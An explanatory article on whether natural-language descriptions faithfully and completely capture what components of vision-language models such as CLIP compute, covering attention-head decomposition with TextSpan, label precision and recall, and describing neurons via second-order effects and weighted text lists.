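# Can natural-language descriptions faithfully and completely capture what a vision-language model computes?

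## What does it mean to describe a model's internals in words?

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. Some match pictures with captions. Others generate text about a picture, as when someone uploads a photo to a chatbot and asks what breed the dog is. In both kinds, training rather than a programmer sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody knows what each number is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. They often report what they find by labeling one internal part of the network in ordinary language, with a phrase such as "dogs" or "photos taken in the desert". Here, a component means any internal part that gets such a description.

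A description of a model component can sound convincing but be wrong, or be accurate but leave out half of what the component does. Accuracy and completeness are separate, and judging either requires first deciding what kind of text the description is and which part of the component's work it is supposed to cover.

### How CLIP matches images with text

Most of the evidence on vision-language models comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries, in the same space. Cosine similarity measures how close two of these vectors are. It is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

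Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N pairs (N = 32,768) with every text in the batch, then adjusts the image and text encoders so that the N true pairings score high and the other N² − N score low. The team had first trained a network to predict the words of the caption, but it learned slowly. Learning to match images with texts was about four times as efficient as even a simplified version of word prediction.

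CLIP ranks texts by how well they fit an image, but it doesn't generate text. To use it as a classifier, people write one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose caption fits the image best. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly this way, without special training on those classes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

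The joint space makes the model's internals easier to describe. Researchers can compare any vector in it with any English sentence, so they can look up which texts lie near the vector instead of guessing what it represents from examples.

### Heads and neurons

CLIP's image encoder comes in several designs, and interpretability researchers mostly study the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which applies the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, directly to a sequence of image patches. The network cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, corresponds to no part of the image but collects information as the computation proceeds, and its final value becomes the output.

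The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in one commonly studied version). Each layer has an attention block followed by a block called an MLP, and each block *adds* its result to the running vectors instead of overwriting them. As Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) set out in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, the image's final vector is therefore a plain sum, if one sets aside a rescaling step that they handle separately:

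image vector = P × (initial class token + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs)

where P is a learned matrix that carries the result into the joint space.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. To update the class token, each head assigns every token a weight, and these weights sum to 1. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix and adds up the weighted results. In effect, it carries information from places in the picture to the class token. Its output is a whole vector, which can point in many directions depending on the image.

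Neurons sit in the MLP blocks and work on one token at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the token's numbers and passes it through a fixed curve to get a single number, its activation. The network multiplies the activation by a vector belonging to the neuron and adds the result to the token's numbers. The neuron can therefore only add more or less of the same vector, which is part of why people are tempted to name it with one word. Researchers also label components that the network's designers never built in. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and researchers label them much as they label neurons.

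Because the output is a sum, researchers can isolate a component's direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the output, leaving out any influence on later components. To see how much a contribution matters, they use mean ablation. They replace the contribution with its average over many images, which removes any information about the particular image, and measure how far accuracy falls. When Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt did this to the direct effects of all the MLPs together in one large CLIP model, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. But neurons also affect the output indirectly, through later attention heads. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced this path and found that neurons in the fairly late layers matter a great deal through it.

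A chat model that accepts images works differently from CLIP. In a common design, an image encoder, often CLIP's own or a similar one, turns the picture into vectors. A small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the user's question, and the language model produces an answer one word-piece at a time. Like CLIP, it has heads and neurons, but it outputs probabilities for the next word-piece rather than one vector to be compared with captions, and what a component does may depend on the question as well as the picture. A method that looks up nearby sentences in CLIP's joint space would need changes to work on such a model.

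### A label, a set of texts, a passage

The shortest description is one label for one component. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) found that most methods for describing neurons in language models produce such labels. Typically, another language model reads text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and proposes what they have in common, such as "references to the 1980s".

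A single label suits a component that responds to one thing, but many components are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. The 2024 study of neurons in CLIP gives the example of a neuron that responds to ships and cars. The label "vehicles" would cover both, but it would also imply that the neuron responds to bicycles and trains, and nothing in the example suggests that it does.

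A set of texts, sometimes with a weight on each, can express more than a single text. For an attention head in CLIP, for example, an algorithm can pick sentences whose vectors together span most of the head's output. Describing the head with these sentences amounts to claiming that its output varies along their directions, which doesn't imply that the head detects each thing they mention.

A description can also cover a single activation, the number or vector that the network produced at one point on one input, such as a photograph, instead of summarising a component. It can run to several sentences and mention details of that photograph, and it need not hold for any other.

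### When, what and how

Whatever its form, a description may concern when a component is active, what it adds to the output, or how it computes this.

Most existing descriptions cover the inputs that activate a component of the model, such as a neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, say that such a description should be a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the component's activation. A reader should be able to use it to tell which images activate the component.

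Knowing when a neuron fires doesn't tell the reader what effect it has. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a language model that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance, but makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. Someone who saw only the inputs would label it "competitive business", and someone who saw only the outputs would label it "war". Both would miss what the inputs and outputs suggest together, which is trade wars and bidding wars. A component may also have no effect worth describing. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes information that a neuron *encodes*, meaning that its activation tracks a concept, from information that the model *uses*. Observing when a neuron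 fires can only establish that it encodes the information.

Researchers pay the least attention to the computation itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a broad review of the field, recommends that a description cover both the causes and the consequences of a component's activity, and criticizes researchers for mostly studying activations and saying little about how the network's weights produce them. Suppose a neuron fires on dogs. It might combine earlier signals for fur and snouts, or for collars and leads. If every dog in a dataset wears a collar, the two kinds of neuron could fire on exactly the same photographs, but their weights would differ, and so would their responses to a stray without a collar. Conversely, a reader with a correct account of the weights would still have to work out, image by image, when the neuron fires.

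### Faithful, plausible, complete

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from work on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An interpretation can be one without the other. As an example of plausibility alone, they describe a system that trains a separate text generator on explanations written by humans. The generator learns to produce explanations that people find sensible, but nothing ties them to the process that led to the decision. The worst case they consider is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

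Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can't measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what drove the model. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also separates plausibility from faithfulness, calling an interpretation plausible if it is convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

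Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about faithfulness in explanations of a model's predictions. Applied to a model's components, their idea means that a description is faithful if its claims are true of what the component does. They don't define completeness, so here a set of descriptions is complete if together they account for all of the behaviour in question. Feldhus and Kopf use a similar pair of terms for inputs. A description has purity if it covers only inputs the component responds to, and coverage if it includes all of them.

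Faithfulness and completeness are both matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue for assessing degrees of faithfulness instead. Researchers have not yet settled how to measure those degrees. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model.

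### The dog-and-hydrant neuron

How well a label fits a neuron is easy to define if we consider only when the neuron is active. Suppose someone labels a neuron "dogs" and tests it on 1,000 photographs, 70 of which show dogs. The neuron fires on 100 photographs, 60 of dogs and 40 of fire hydrants. It does not fire on the other 10 photographs of dogs.

Huang and colleagues, who studied neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, read a label as the claim that the neuron fires on *all and only* the inputs that fit it. The label is then a prediction that can fail in two ways. *Precision* is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires, here 60/70 = 0.86. *Recall* is the share of the neuron's firings that the label accounts for, here 60/100 = 0.60. So "dogs" is largely true of this neuron but clearly incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same convention for image models.

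Other labels do better on one number and worse on the other. Suppose the set also contains 50 photographs of hydrants, none of which includes a dog. Suppose too that 15 of the dogs are terriers, all of which activate the neuron, and that 600 of the photographs were taken outdoors, including every one that activates the neuron.

| Label | Photographs that fit | Of these, neuron fires on | Precision | Recall |
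|---|---|---|---|---|
| terriers | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| dogs | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| dogs or fire hydrants | 120 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| outdoor scenes | 600 | 100 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The label "terriers" is always right when it predicts that the neuron will fire, but it explains almost none of the firings, while "outdoor scenes" covers every firing but is useless for predicting them. Oikarinen and colleagues sort most real failures into labels that are too specific and labels that are too generic, and they count a label that names only one concept of a polysemantic neuron as too specific. "Dogs" is mainly too specific, but it is also slightly too generic because the neuron doesn't fire for 10 of the dogs.

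The numbers also depend on choices unrelated to the neuron. Removing the hydrants from the test set raises the recall of "dogs" from 0.60 to 1.00, though the neuron is unchanged. A label can therefore look complete only because the test set lacks pictures of the other things that activate the neuron. Someone must also decide whether a wolf, a plush toy or a cartoon beagle counts as a dog. Huang and colleagues had this problem with the label "years between 2000 and 2003", which in English may or may not include the end points, and they remark that explanations often need explanations of their own. Deciding such cases takes human judgement about what the word means, but whether the neuron fired is still a fact about the network, so the test doesn't go against Jacovi and Goldberg's warning.

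Counting firings works when a component's activation is a single number with a sensible cut-off. An attention head outputs a vector, so there is no single point at which it "fires". For vectors, researchers rebuild the output from the directions of the chosen texts and report the variance explained, which is the share of the output's variation across inputs that the rebuilt version recovers. The score is 100% if the rebuilt version follows every change and 0% if it does no better than always giving the average output.

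## Can sets of texts stand in for CLIP's attention heads?

An attention head in CLIP outputs a vector, so describing it usually takes several texts, enough to cover the main directions in which the vector varies across images. In a 2023 study of CLIP's image encoder, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced TextSpan, an algorithm that picks these texts from a long list of candidates. They ran it on 64 heads and replaced each head's output with the part its texts could express. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 75.25% to 72.77%, so the sets of texts could more or less stand in for the heads on this task. Some sets have a clear theme, such as shapes or letters, but the texts in others seem unrelated.

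### From one image vector to a sum over heads and patches

CLIP computes its image vector by adding the initial class token, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, then multiplying the sum by a learned matrix P. Multiplying each part by P before adding gives the same result, so each layer has its own term in the image vector.

The attention terms split further, since each head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens. If z is a token's vector, W the head's learned matrix and α the attention weight, then

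c(i, l, h) = P × α × W × z

is what head h in layer l adds to the image vector from token i. Adding these terms over all tokens gives the head's whole contribution. Adding them over all layers and heads instead gives the contribution of one image patch. Gandelsman and colleagues worked mostly with ViT-L-14, a large CLIP model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives it 256 patches and a class token, so the attention part of the image vector is a sum of 98,688 terms.

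Each term includes the multiplication by P, so it lies in the joint space and can be compared with texts. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. CLIP scores a caption by the dot product of the image vector and the caption's vector, after dividing each by its length. Since the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, the score is exactly the sum of one share from each term. For example, if "a photo taken in Paris" has a dot product of 10 with an image vector, one head might supply 4, another −1, and everything else 7. Dividing by the image vector's length scales every share by the same factor, so it doesn't change which caption scores highest.

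Layer normalization, a rescaling step just before P, complicates the sum. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts by learned amounts. The researchers ran the model on each image, recorded the average and standard deviation, and used them to treat the step as a scaling plus a shift. They included the scaling in P and divided the shift equally among the terms. The sum stays exact, but the scaling for each image depends on all the terms, so a head's share is not quite independent of the other heads.

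The derivation is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that comparing a single head's term with text is meaningful. Training pushed the complete image vector towards the matching caption, but never did this for individual heads' terms. Any vector in the joint space has a dot product with the embedding of every English sentence, regardless of what the head that produced it computes.

### Narrowing the study to 64 heads

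Labelling every component would take a lot of work, so the researchers first looked for the ones with a large direct effect. They used three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on a public dataset of about two billion captioned images. To find these components, they used mean ablation, replacing direct effects with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, and measured zero-shot accuracy.

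| Model | Unchanged | MLP layers averaged | Class token's attention to itself averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

The MLP layers contribute little directly. The loss is largest in the smallest model, at about three points, and is only 1.13 points in ViT-L-14. The class token's attention to itself matters even less, so nearly all the useful information comes from the image patches.

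They then averaged the direct effects of the attention layers, starting with the first layer and adding one at a time. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell drastically. In ViT-L-14, these are layers 20 to 23, counting from zero, and they contain 64 heads.

The first twenty layers ran as usual throughout this experiment, and the last four layers still received everything they had computed. The averaging removed only what the early layers add directly to the output, so the result does not show that those layers do nothing. Gandelsman and colleagues do not study indirect effects, which they list as a limitation. A set of texts for a late head therefore covers what the head adds to the image vector, but not how earlier layers prepared the information or what the head passes on to later heads.

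### How TextSpan picks the texts

TextSpan picks texts for each head from a pool of candidates. To build the pool, the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, generic image descriptions with one characteristic each, and gave it examples such as "Warm indoor scene". They then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed in the first results, including colors and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences. The extra requests probably made some of the lists more consistent, since TextSpan can only pick texts about five different letters for a head if the pool contains them.

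For a given head, the algorithm starts with the head's outputs on many images and the vectors of all the candidate texts. It removes from each text vector whatever lies in directions that the head's outputs never take. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the dot product of every text vector with the head's output on every image, and work out how much each text's dot products vary across the images.
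2. Keep the text with the largest variance.
3. Subtract from every head output the part that lies along the chosen text's vector, and subtract the same direction from every text vector.
4. Repeat with what is left, until the list has the desired number of texts.

The subtraction stops the algorithm from picking five descriptions that mean the same thing. Once "a photo of a desert" is on the list, the algorithm judges "a picture of sand dunes" only by what it adds to the desert description.

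The aim is to find a set of texts T with as much explained variance as possible, where

V(T) = (1/K) × Σₖ ‖ Proj_T(cₖ − c̄) ‖²

K is the number of images, cₖ is the head's output on image k, and c̄ is its average output. Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that a weighted sum of the chosen text vectors can reproduce, and the double bars stand for length. Dividing V(T) by the total variance of the head's outputs gives the share of that variance the texts explain. Because the formula subtracts the average, anything a head adds equally to every image doesn't affect the result.

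Principal component analysis, the standard way to find directions of greatest variance, has an exact solution, but the directions it finds may not match any sentence. No such formula exists for choosing the best set of sentences. TextSpan takes the best text available at each step, which is simple but can miss a better combination.

To illustrate the arithmetic in two dimensions instead of 768, suppose a head's outputs on four images, after subtracting their average, are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared lengths are 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the total variance is the average of these, 10/4 = 2.5. The pool has three texts.

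| Text | Vector | Variance, first round | What remains of the vector | Variance, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sandy beach | (1, 0) | 2.00 | (0, 0) | 0.00 |
| a beach party | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| a party | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 1) | 0.50 |

In the first round, "a sandy beach" has dot products of 2, −2, 0 and 0 with the four outputs. Their variance is 8/4 = 2, the largest of the three, so TextSpan picks it, and it explains 2/2.5 = 80% of the variance. Removing its direction from the outputs leaves (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The dot products with "a party" now have the largest variance, 0.5, so TextSpan picks it next, which brings the explained variance to 100%.

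TextSpan didn't pick "a beach party" in the second round only because its remainder is short. The method doesn't stretch the leftover vectors back to full length, so it favours texts that still have a lot to add. The choice made no difference to explained variance, because "a sandy beach" and "a beach party" can also reproduce every point in the plane and would have reached 100% too.

If the pool had not contained "a party", the finished list would have read "a sandy beach, a beach party". A reader would naturally conclude that the head is about beaches, even though "a beach party" was picked only for its party half. Real lists have the same problem because they show each sentence in full, while the method picks it only for the part of its vector that overlaps with the head's outputs and not with the earlier picks.

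A text on the list can also mislead, because it means only that the head's output moves along the text's direction, and on many images the output may move the opposite way. For example, the outputs (2, 0) and (−2, 0) count equally towards the variance along "a sandy beach", though (−2, 0) points directly away from it.

### Replacing the heads with their texts

In their main test, Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on all 64 late heads of ViT-L-14 and kept 60 texts for each. They simultaneously replaced every late head's output with its projection onto that head's 60 texts, and averaged the MLP layers and the first twenty attention layers. This version of CLIP scored 72.77%, a loss of 2.48 points. Averaging the MLP layers alone lowered the score by 1.13 points. If the losses add up, averaging the early attention layers and switching to texts together account for only the remaining 1.35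 points.

Going from 768 numbers to 60 is a smaller reduction than it seems, because each head's matrix W passes the incoming vector through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly splits each head of a model with the same design into 64 directions. Sixty texts can cover nearly everything such a head can add, even if they are poorly chosen, so the comparison with other pools is more informative than the 72.77% alone.

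The researchers compared their ChatGPT sentences with the 3,498 most common English words and with 3,498 random vectors. They tried sets of 10 to 60 per head, in steps of 10, and the sentences gave the highest accuracy at every size. So the sentences line up with the heads' main directions better than single words or random vectors do.

They also built a larger pool by asking ChatGPT to describe 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class. The resulting 28,767 sentences gave higher accuracy with short lists, but at 60 texts per head the two ChatGPT pools performed about equally well. Besides its size, the larger pool had the advantage of describing the same classes that the test uses.

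None of these results show whether the individual texts are right, because any other 60 texts that span the same directions would give exactly the same accuracy, as with the two pairs in the beach example.

### Heads with a clear role and heads without one

Sixty texts are too many to take in, so people read the first few and try to name what they share. Here are the first five texts, shortened, for eight of the heads in ViT-L-14.

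| Head | First five texts | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul | places |
| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval; rectangle; sphere | shapes |
| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F, D, T and X | letters |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen | numbers |
| Layer 22, head 7 | winter; spring blooms; autumn leaves; summer; posed shot | seasons, except for the last |
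| Layer 21, head 7 | pin; thimble; bookmark; Rwanda; pen | small objects, except for Rwanda |
| Layer 21, head 3 | timekeeping mechanism; Canadian lakes; Andorra; sports challenge; Namib Desert | nothing obvious |
| Layer 22, head 9 | food; soap bubbles; music performance; hands in an embrace; futuristic technology | nothing obvious |

Gandelsman and colleagues name the clearest heads, such as "Geo-locations", "Shapes" and "Letters". Other heads have lists about colors, animals or textures. (Their main table puts the texture head in layer 23, but their full listing has the same five texts under layer 22, head 0.) They call layer 23, head 10 "Counting", but the name fits slightly loosely. Some of its texts describe the number of people in a picture and others describe pictures of numbers, which needn't go together. In layer 20, the earliest of the four layers, few lists have a clear theme.

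The accuracy test doesn't cover the role names, which people add after TextSpan has produced its texts. The 72.77% accuracy comes from using all 60 texts per head, while a name like "Shapes" comes from someone reading the first five. The other 55 might be much more varied.

Even a text that looks easy to understand can mean different things for different heads. "An image with dogs" is among the first five texts for four heads. In layer 22, head 6, the other four texts describe wildlife, soaring birds, a dragonfly and cats. In layer 21, head 2, they describe a woman, a man, energetic children and a baby. In layer 21, head 4, they describe a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. The dog text presumably overlaps with the first of these heads on animals and with the second on living subjects more generally. Its overlap with the third is hard to guess.

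Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three explanations for heads without a clear role. The head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack sentences for the property it does correspond to, or several heads may work together, so that their outputs make sense only in combination. A gap in the pool is the easiest to check, because researchers can add sentences and see whether the list becomes more coherent. Cooperation between heads is harder to check, because TextSpan analyzes each head separately and adding sentences would not reveal a role they share.

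The researchers found the images for which a head's output was most similar to its first text, and these images matched the descriptions. They repeated this with the first ten texts of three randomly chosen heads and found a match in most cases. This is reasonable evidence that the texts relate to something visible, though it covers only the images most similar to each text. In another check, they compared images with each other using the output of a single head. For the same starting picture, the closest matches by a color head's output showed black-and-white objects, while those by a counting head's output showed two objects. The researchers also removed heads with location texts to make CLIP rely less on backgrounds.

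### Where in the picture a contribution comes from

The same sum can be split by image patch instead of by head. Taking the dot product of each patch's contribution with a caption's representation gives a map of how much each part of the image contributes to the match. Applying a cut-off to the map gives an outline of the object. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, Gandelsman and colleagues' maps classified 75.21% of pixels correctly as object or background. GradCAM, a standard heatmap method and the best of the six alternatives on this measure, classified 70.27% correctly.

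Splitting CLIP's image representation by both head and patch shows which parts of an image contribute to a head's match with a text. Layer 22, head 13 has a list of texts about places, and its strongest text for one photograph was "Photo taken in Paris, France". The contributing patches showed the Eiffel Tower. For a head with a list of shapes, the patches that contributed to "isosceles triangle" contained triangles. These maps give a text some support that a list can't provide, because there is no particular reason for a wrong text to highlight the relevant part of the image.

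However, a bright patch marks where the late head collected information, which may have started out somewhere else in the image, because earlier attention layers have mixed information between patches many times by layer 20. This is another indirect effect that the sum leaves out.

### What later work has added

Naming the roles by hand is slow and subjective, and several teams have tried to automate the naming or measure its quality. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to the heads of several CLIP models and used ChatGPT to name the property each head's texts share. It found that larger CLIP models are less entangled, meaning roughly that they keep different properties further apart. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduced a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's texts fit its concept label.

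*DeAR* (2026) sorts TextSpan's phrases for a smaller model, ViT-B-16, into 12 concepts, including location, animal, photographic style and emotion. It then calculates a "Concept Entropy" for each head from the share of its phrases that belong to each concept. The entropy is low when most phrases belong to one concept and high when they are spread out. With the usual entropy formula, five phrases from one concept score 0, and five from five different concepts score 2.32. The list with a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a pen and Rwanda would score 0.72 if the objects all count as one concept. *DeAR* puts heads with intermediate scores in a separate class, "Mixed Heads", which seems sensible because many lists are nearly but not quite about one thing.

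These scores make the idea of a clear role more precise, but they measure only whether TextSpan's phrases agree with each other. If the pool led TextSpan to choose five similar but misleading sentences for a head, the head would still get an excellent score.

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the last four layers. They suppressed each of the 144 heads in a 12-layer CLIP model for Chinese captions, one at a time, and measured how well the model then found the right image for a caption. They shrank the head's attention to the image patches while the model was running, so the change also affected later layers. The five heads whose suppression helped most were all in the last four layers, which fits the earlier finding that these layers have the largest direct effects. Suppressing the head that gave the biggest improvement raised average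 recall from 79.9 to 81.1. A head can therefore make the model worse at its task, and a list of texts does not show this.

Image models that never learned from captions have no joint image-text space. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* automates the split into components for other vision transformers, then uses a linear map to carry each component's contribution into CLIP's space. This lets texts describe components in many more models, though the mapping could distort the descriptions.

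Gentile and colleagues object to TextSpan's reliance on images because it can't list a direction that never varies in the chosen images, even if the head would respond strongly to other images. Their method, SITH, uses the head's weights instead of images. It splits the matrix W into 64 pairs of directions, each pair with a strength. In each pair, one direction is what the head picks up from a token, and the other is what it adds to the output as a result. SITH then describes each direction separately with a few texts, whereas TextSpan gives one list for the whole head.

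The algorithm first chooses the text most similar to the direction. It then adds texts that match the part still unexplained, with a bonus for similarity to those already chosen, and recalculates the weights after each addition. Weights can't be negative, which avoids TextSpan's problem of counting texts that the output points away from. The bonus makes the lists easier to read, but it also partly builds in their coherence, so a coherent list is weaker evidence that the head itself is coherent than it would be under TextSpan.

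For layer 22, head 7, the texts assigned to the strongest direction include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TextSpan lists the four seasons for the same head, starting with winter. The agreement is encouraging because TextSpan used the head's outputs on images, while the other method used only its weights. The methods aren't fully independent, since both rely on CLIP's text encoder to supply the words. As Gentile and colleagues point out, how much a direction contributes in practice also depends on the incoming tokens and the attention weights, so images are needed to measure how often a head adds what its weights allow.

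Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used no candidate texts in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a separate encoder for each head, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to break the head's output into features. For each feature, they used CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate it are to one another. They also placed printed words on images and measured how much each feature depended on the patches containing the words. Some heads consisted mostly of object features, each activated by similar-looking images. Others had features whose images shared only some printed text. This supports TextSpan's finding that certain late heads specialize in letters, without relying on a pool of candidate texts chosen to include letters. Many heads fell between the two groups, and Liu and colleagues left them unassigned.

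## Can neurons and whole image embeddings be written as weighted lists of texts?

A neuron in CLIP changes the image vector mostly along one direction, which researchers can approximate with a weighted sum of text vectors. They can approximate an image's whole vector, or embedding, in the same way. Long lists of texts reproduce CLIP's accuracy well but are hard to read. Shortening them lowers accuracy slightly on some tasks and a great deal on others.

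### Why removing a neuron reveals little

Measuring direct effects worked for attention heads but is of little use for neurons, because the MLP layers contribute little directly. The obvious alternative is to replace a neuron's activation with its average while the rest of the network runs as usual. This measures the neuron's indirect effect, meaning everything it influences by any route.

Removing a neuron can also mislead, because a small change in the output doesn't show that the neuron was doing nothing. Many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept, so the output may barely change when one of them is gone. Other components make up for the removed one, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues, in their 2024 study of neurons, cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that found self-repair in language models.

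### Following a neuron through the attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues instead traced one kind of route, from a neuron through a later attention head to the output. They call the total over all such routes the neuron's second-order effect:

second-order effect = Σ (p × α) × (P × W × w)

The sum runs over all tokens and all heads in later layers. p is the neuron's activation on a token and w is the neuron's vector. As in the sum for heads, α is the attention weight, W is the head's matrix and P is the map into the joint space. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on some patch and a later head gives that patch a weight of 0.2, the head adds 0.6 × PWw to the image vector. Apart from the rescaling in layer normalization, only the 0.6 changes from image to image.

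All of these values come from a single ordinary run of the model, so no other part of the model can compensate. To compare the two kinds of effect, the researchers used layer 9 (counting from zero) of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers. They replaced the effects of all the layer's neurons with their averages at once and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They also measured how much of the effects' variance lies along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

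| Effect | Accuracy after averaging it away | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

An intact CLIP model of this design scores about 62%, according to *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026). The model therefore performs fairly well without information from these neurons. The 29.6% is the score when the neurons' contribution is removed from the image vector but everything else stays as if they were still working. It shows that a lot of useful information reaches the vector through these neurons, but it overstates how much the model depends on them.

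The formula also omits some of a neuron's effects. A neuron can change later heads' attention weights by altering the queries and keys used to calculate them, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not study this. They also did not study how neurons affect one another. For example, a neuron that pushes towards "dog" might be inactive when another is pushing towards "frog". Finally, each term passes through only one later head, so the sum leaves out longer routes, such as those through two heads in a row.

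### One direction for each neuron

The neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B-32, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In the larger ViT-L-14, the effects are spread over more layers, and replacing any one layer's effects with their average reduces accuracy less. Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. When the researchers replaced a neuron's effect with its average on all images except those where the effect was strong, accuracy hardly changed.

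They then approximated each neuron's effect on an image I as

effect ≈ x(I) × r + b

where r is the first principal component of the neuron's strongest effects, x(I) is the size of the effect along r on that image, and b is the average effect. Replacing the effects of every neuron in a layer with this approximation made a negligible difference to accuracy. This is surprising given that one direction explains only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9. Perhaps the rest largely cancels out over thousands of neurons, or perhaps it matters for something other than telling ImageNet's classes apart. In either case, any description of r alone leaves it out.

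The formula also suggests that the rest comes from differences between the later heads. Each head has its own matrix, so a neuron adds a different fixed vector through each one, and the total stays on one line only if those vectors roughly align. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network ending in one attention layer. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 70.7% unmodified, 66.9% with one direction per neuron, and 70.0% with four. When they split each neuron's contribution by attention head, one direction per neuron-head pair was enough to keep the full 70.7%. The algebra more or less guarantees this, since each pair has only one vector. Splitting by head leaves many more components to describe, although replacing the contributions of the least important 80% of pairs with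 their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

### From a direction to a list of texts

To describe r, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote it as a weighted sum of m text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

With only one direction to match, they used a standard algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit instead of TextSpan:

1. Find the text vector that lines up best with r, in either the same or the opposite direction.
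2. Adjust the weights of all the texts chosen so far to bring their sum as close to r as possible.
3. Subtract this sum from r.
4. Repeat with the remainder until the list has m texts.

They tried lists of 4 to 128 texts from three pools: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 ChatGPT descriptions of ImageNet classes. They then replaced r with the sum of each neuron's texts for all the neurons in layer 9. Accuracy approached its original level at 128 texts per neuron. Descriptions did better than single words when the lists were short, but the difference disappeared as the lists grew.

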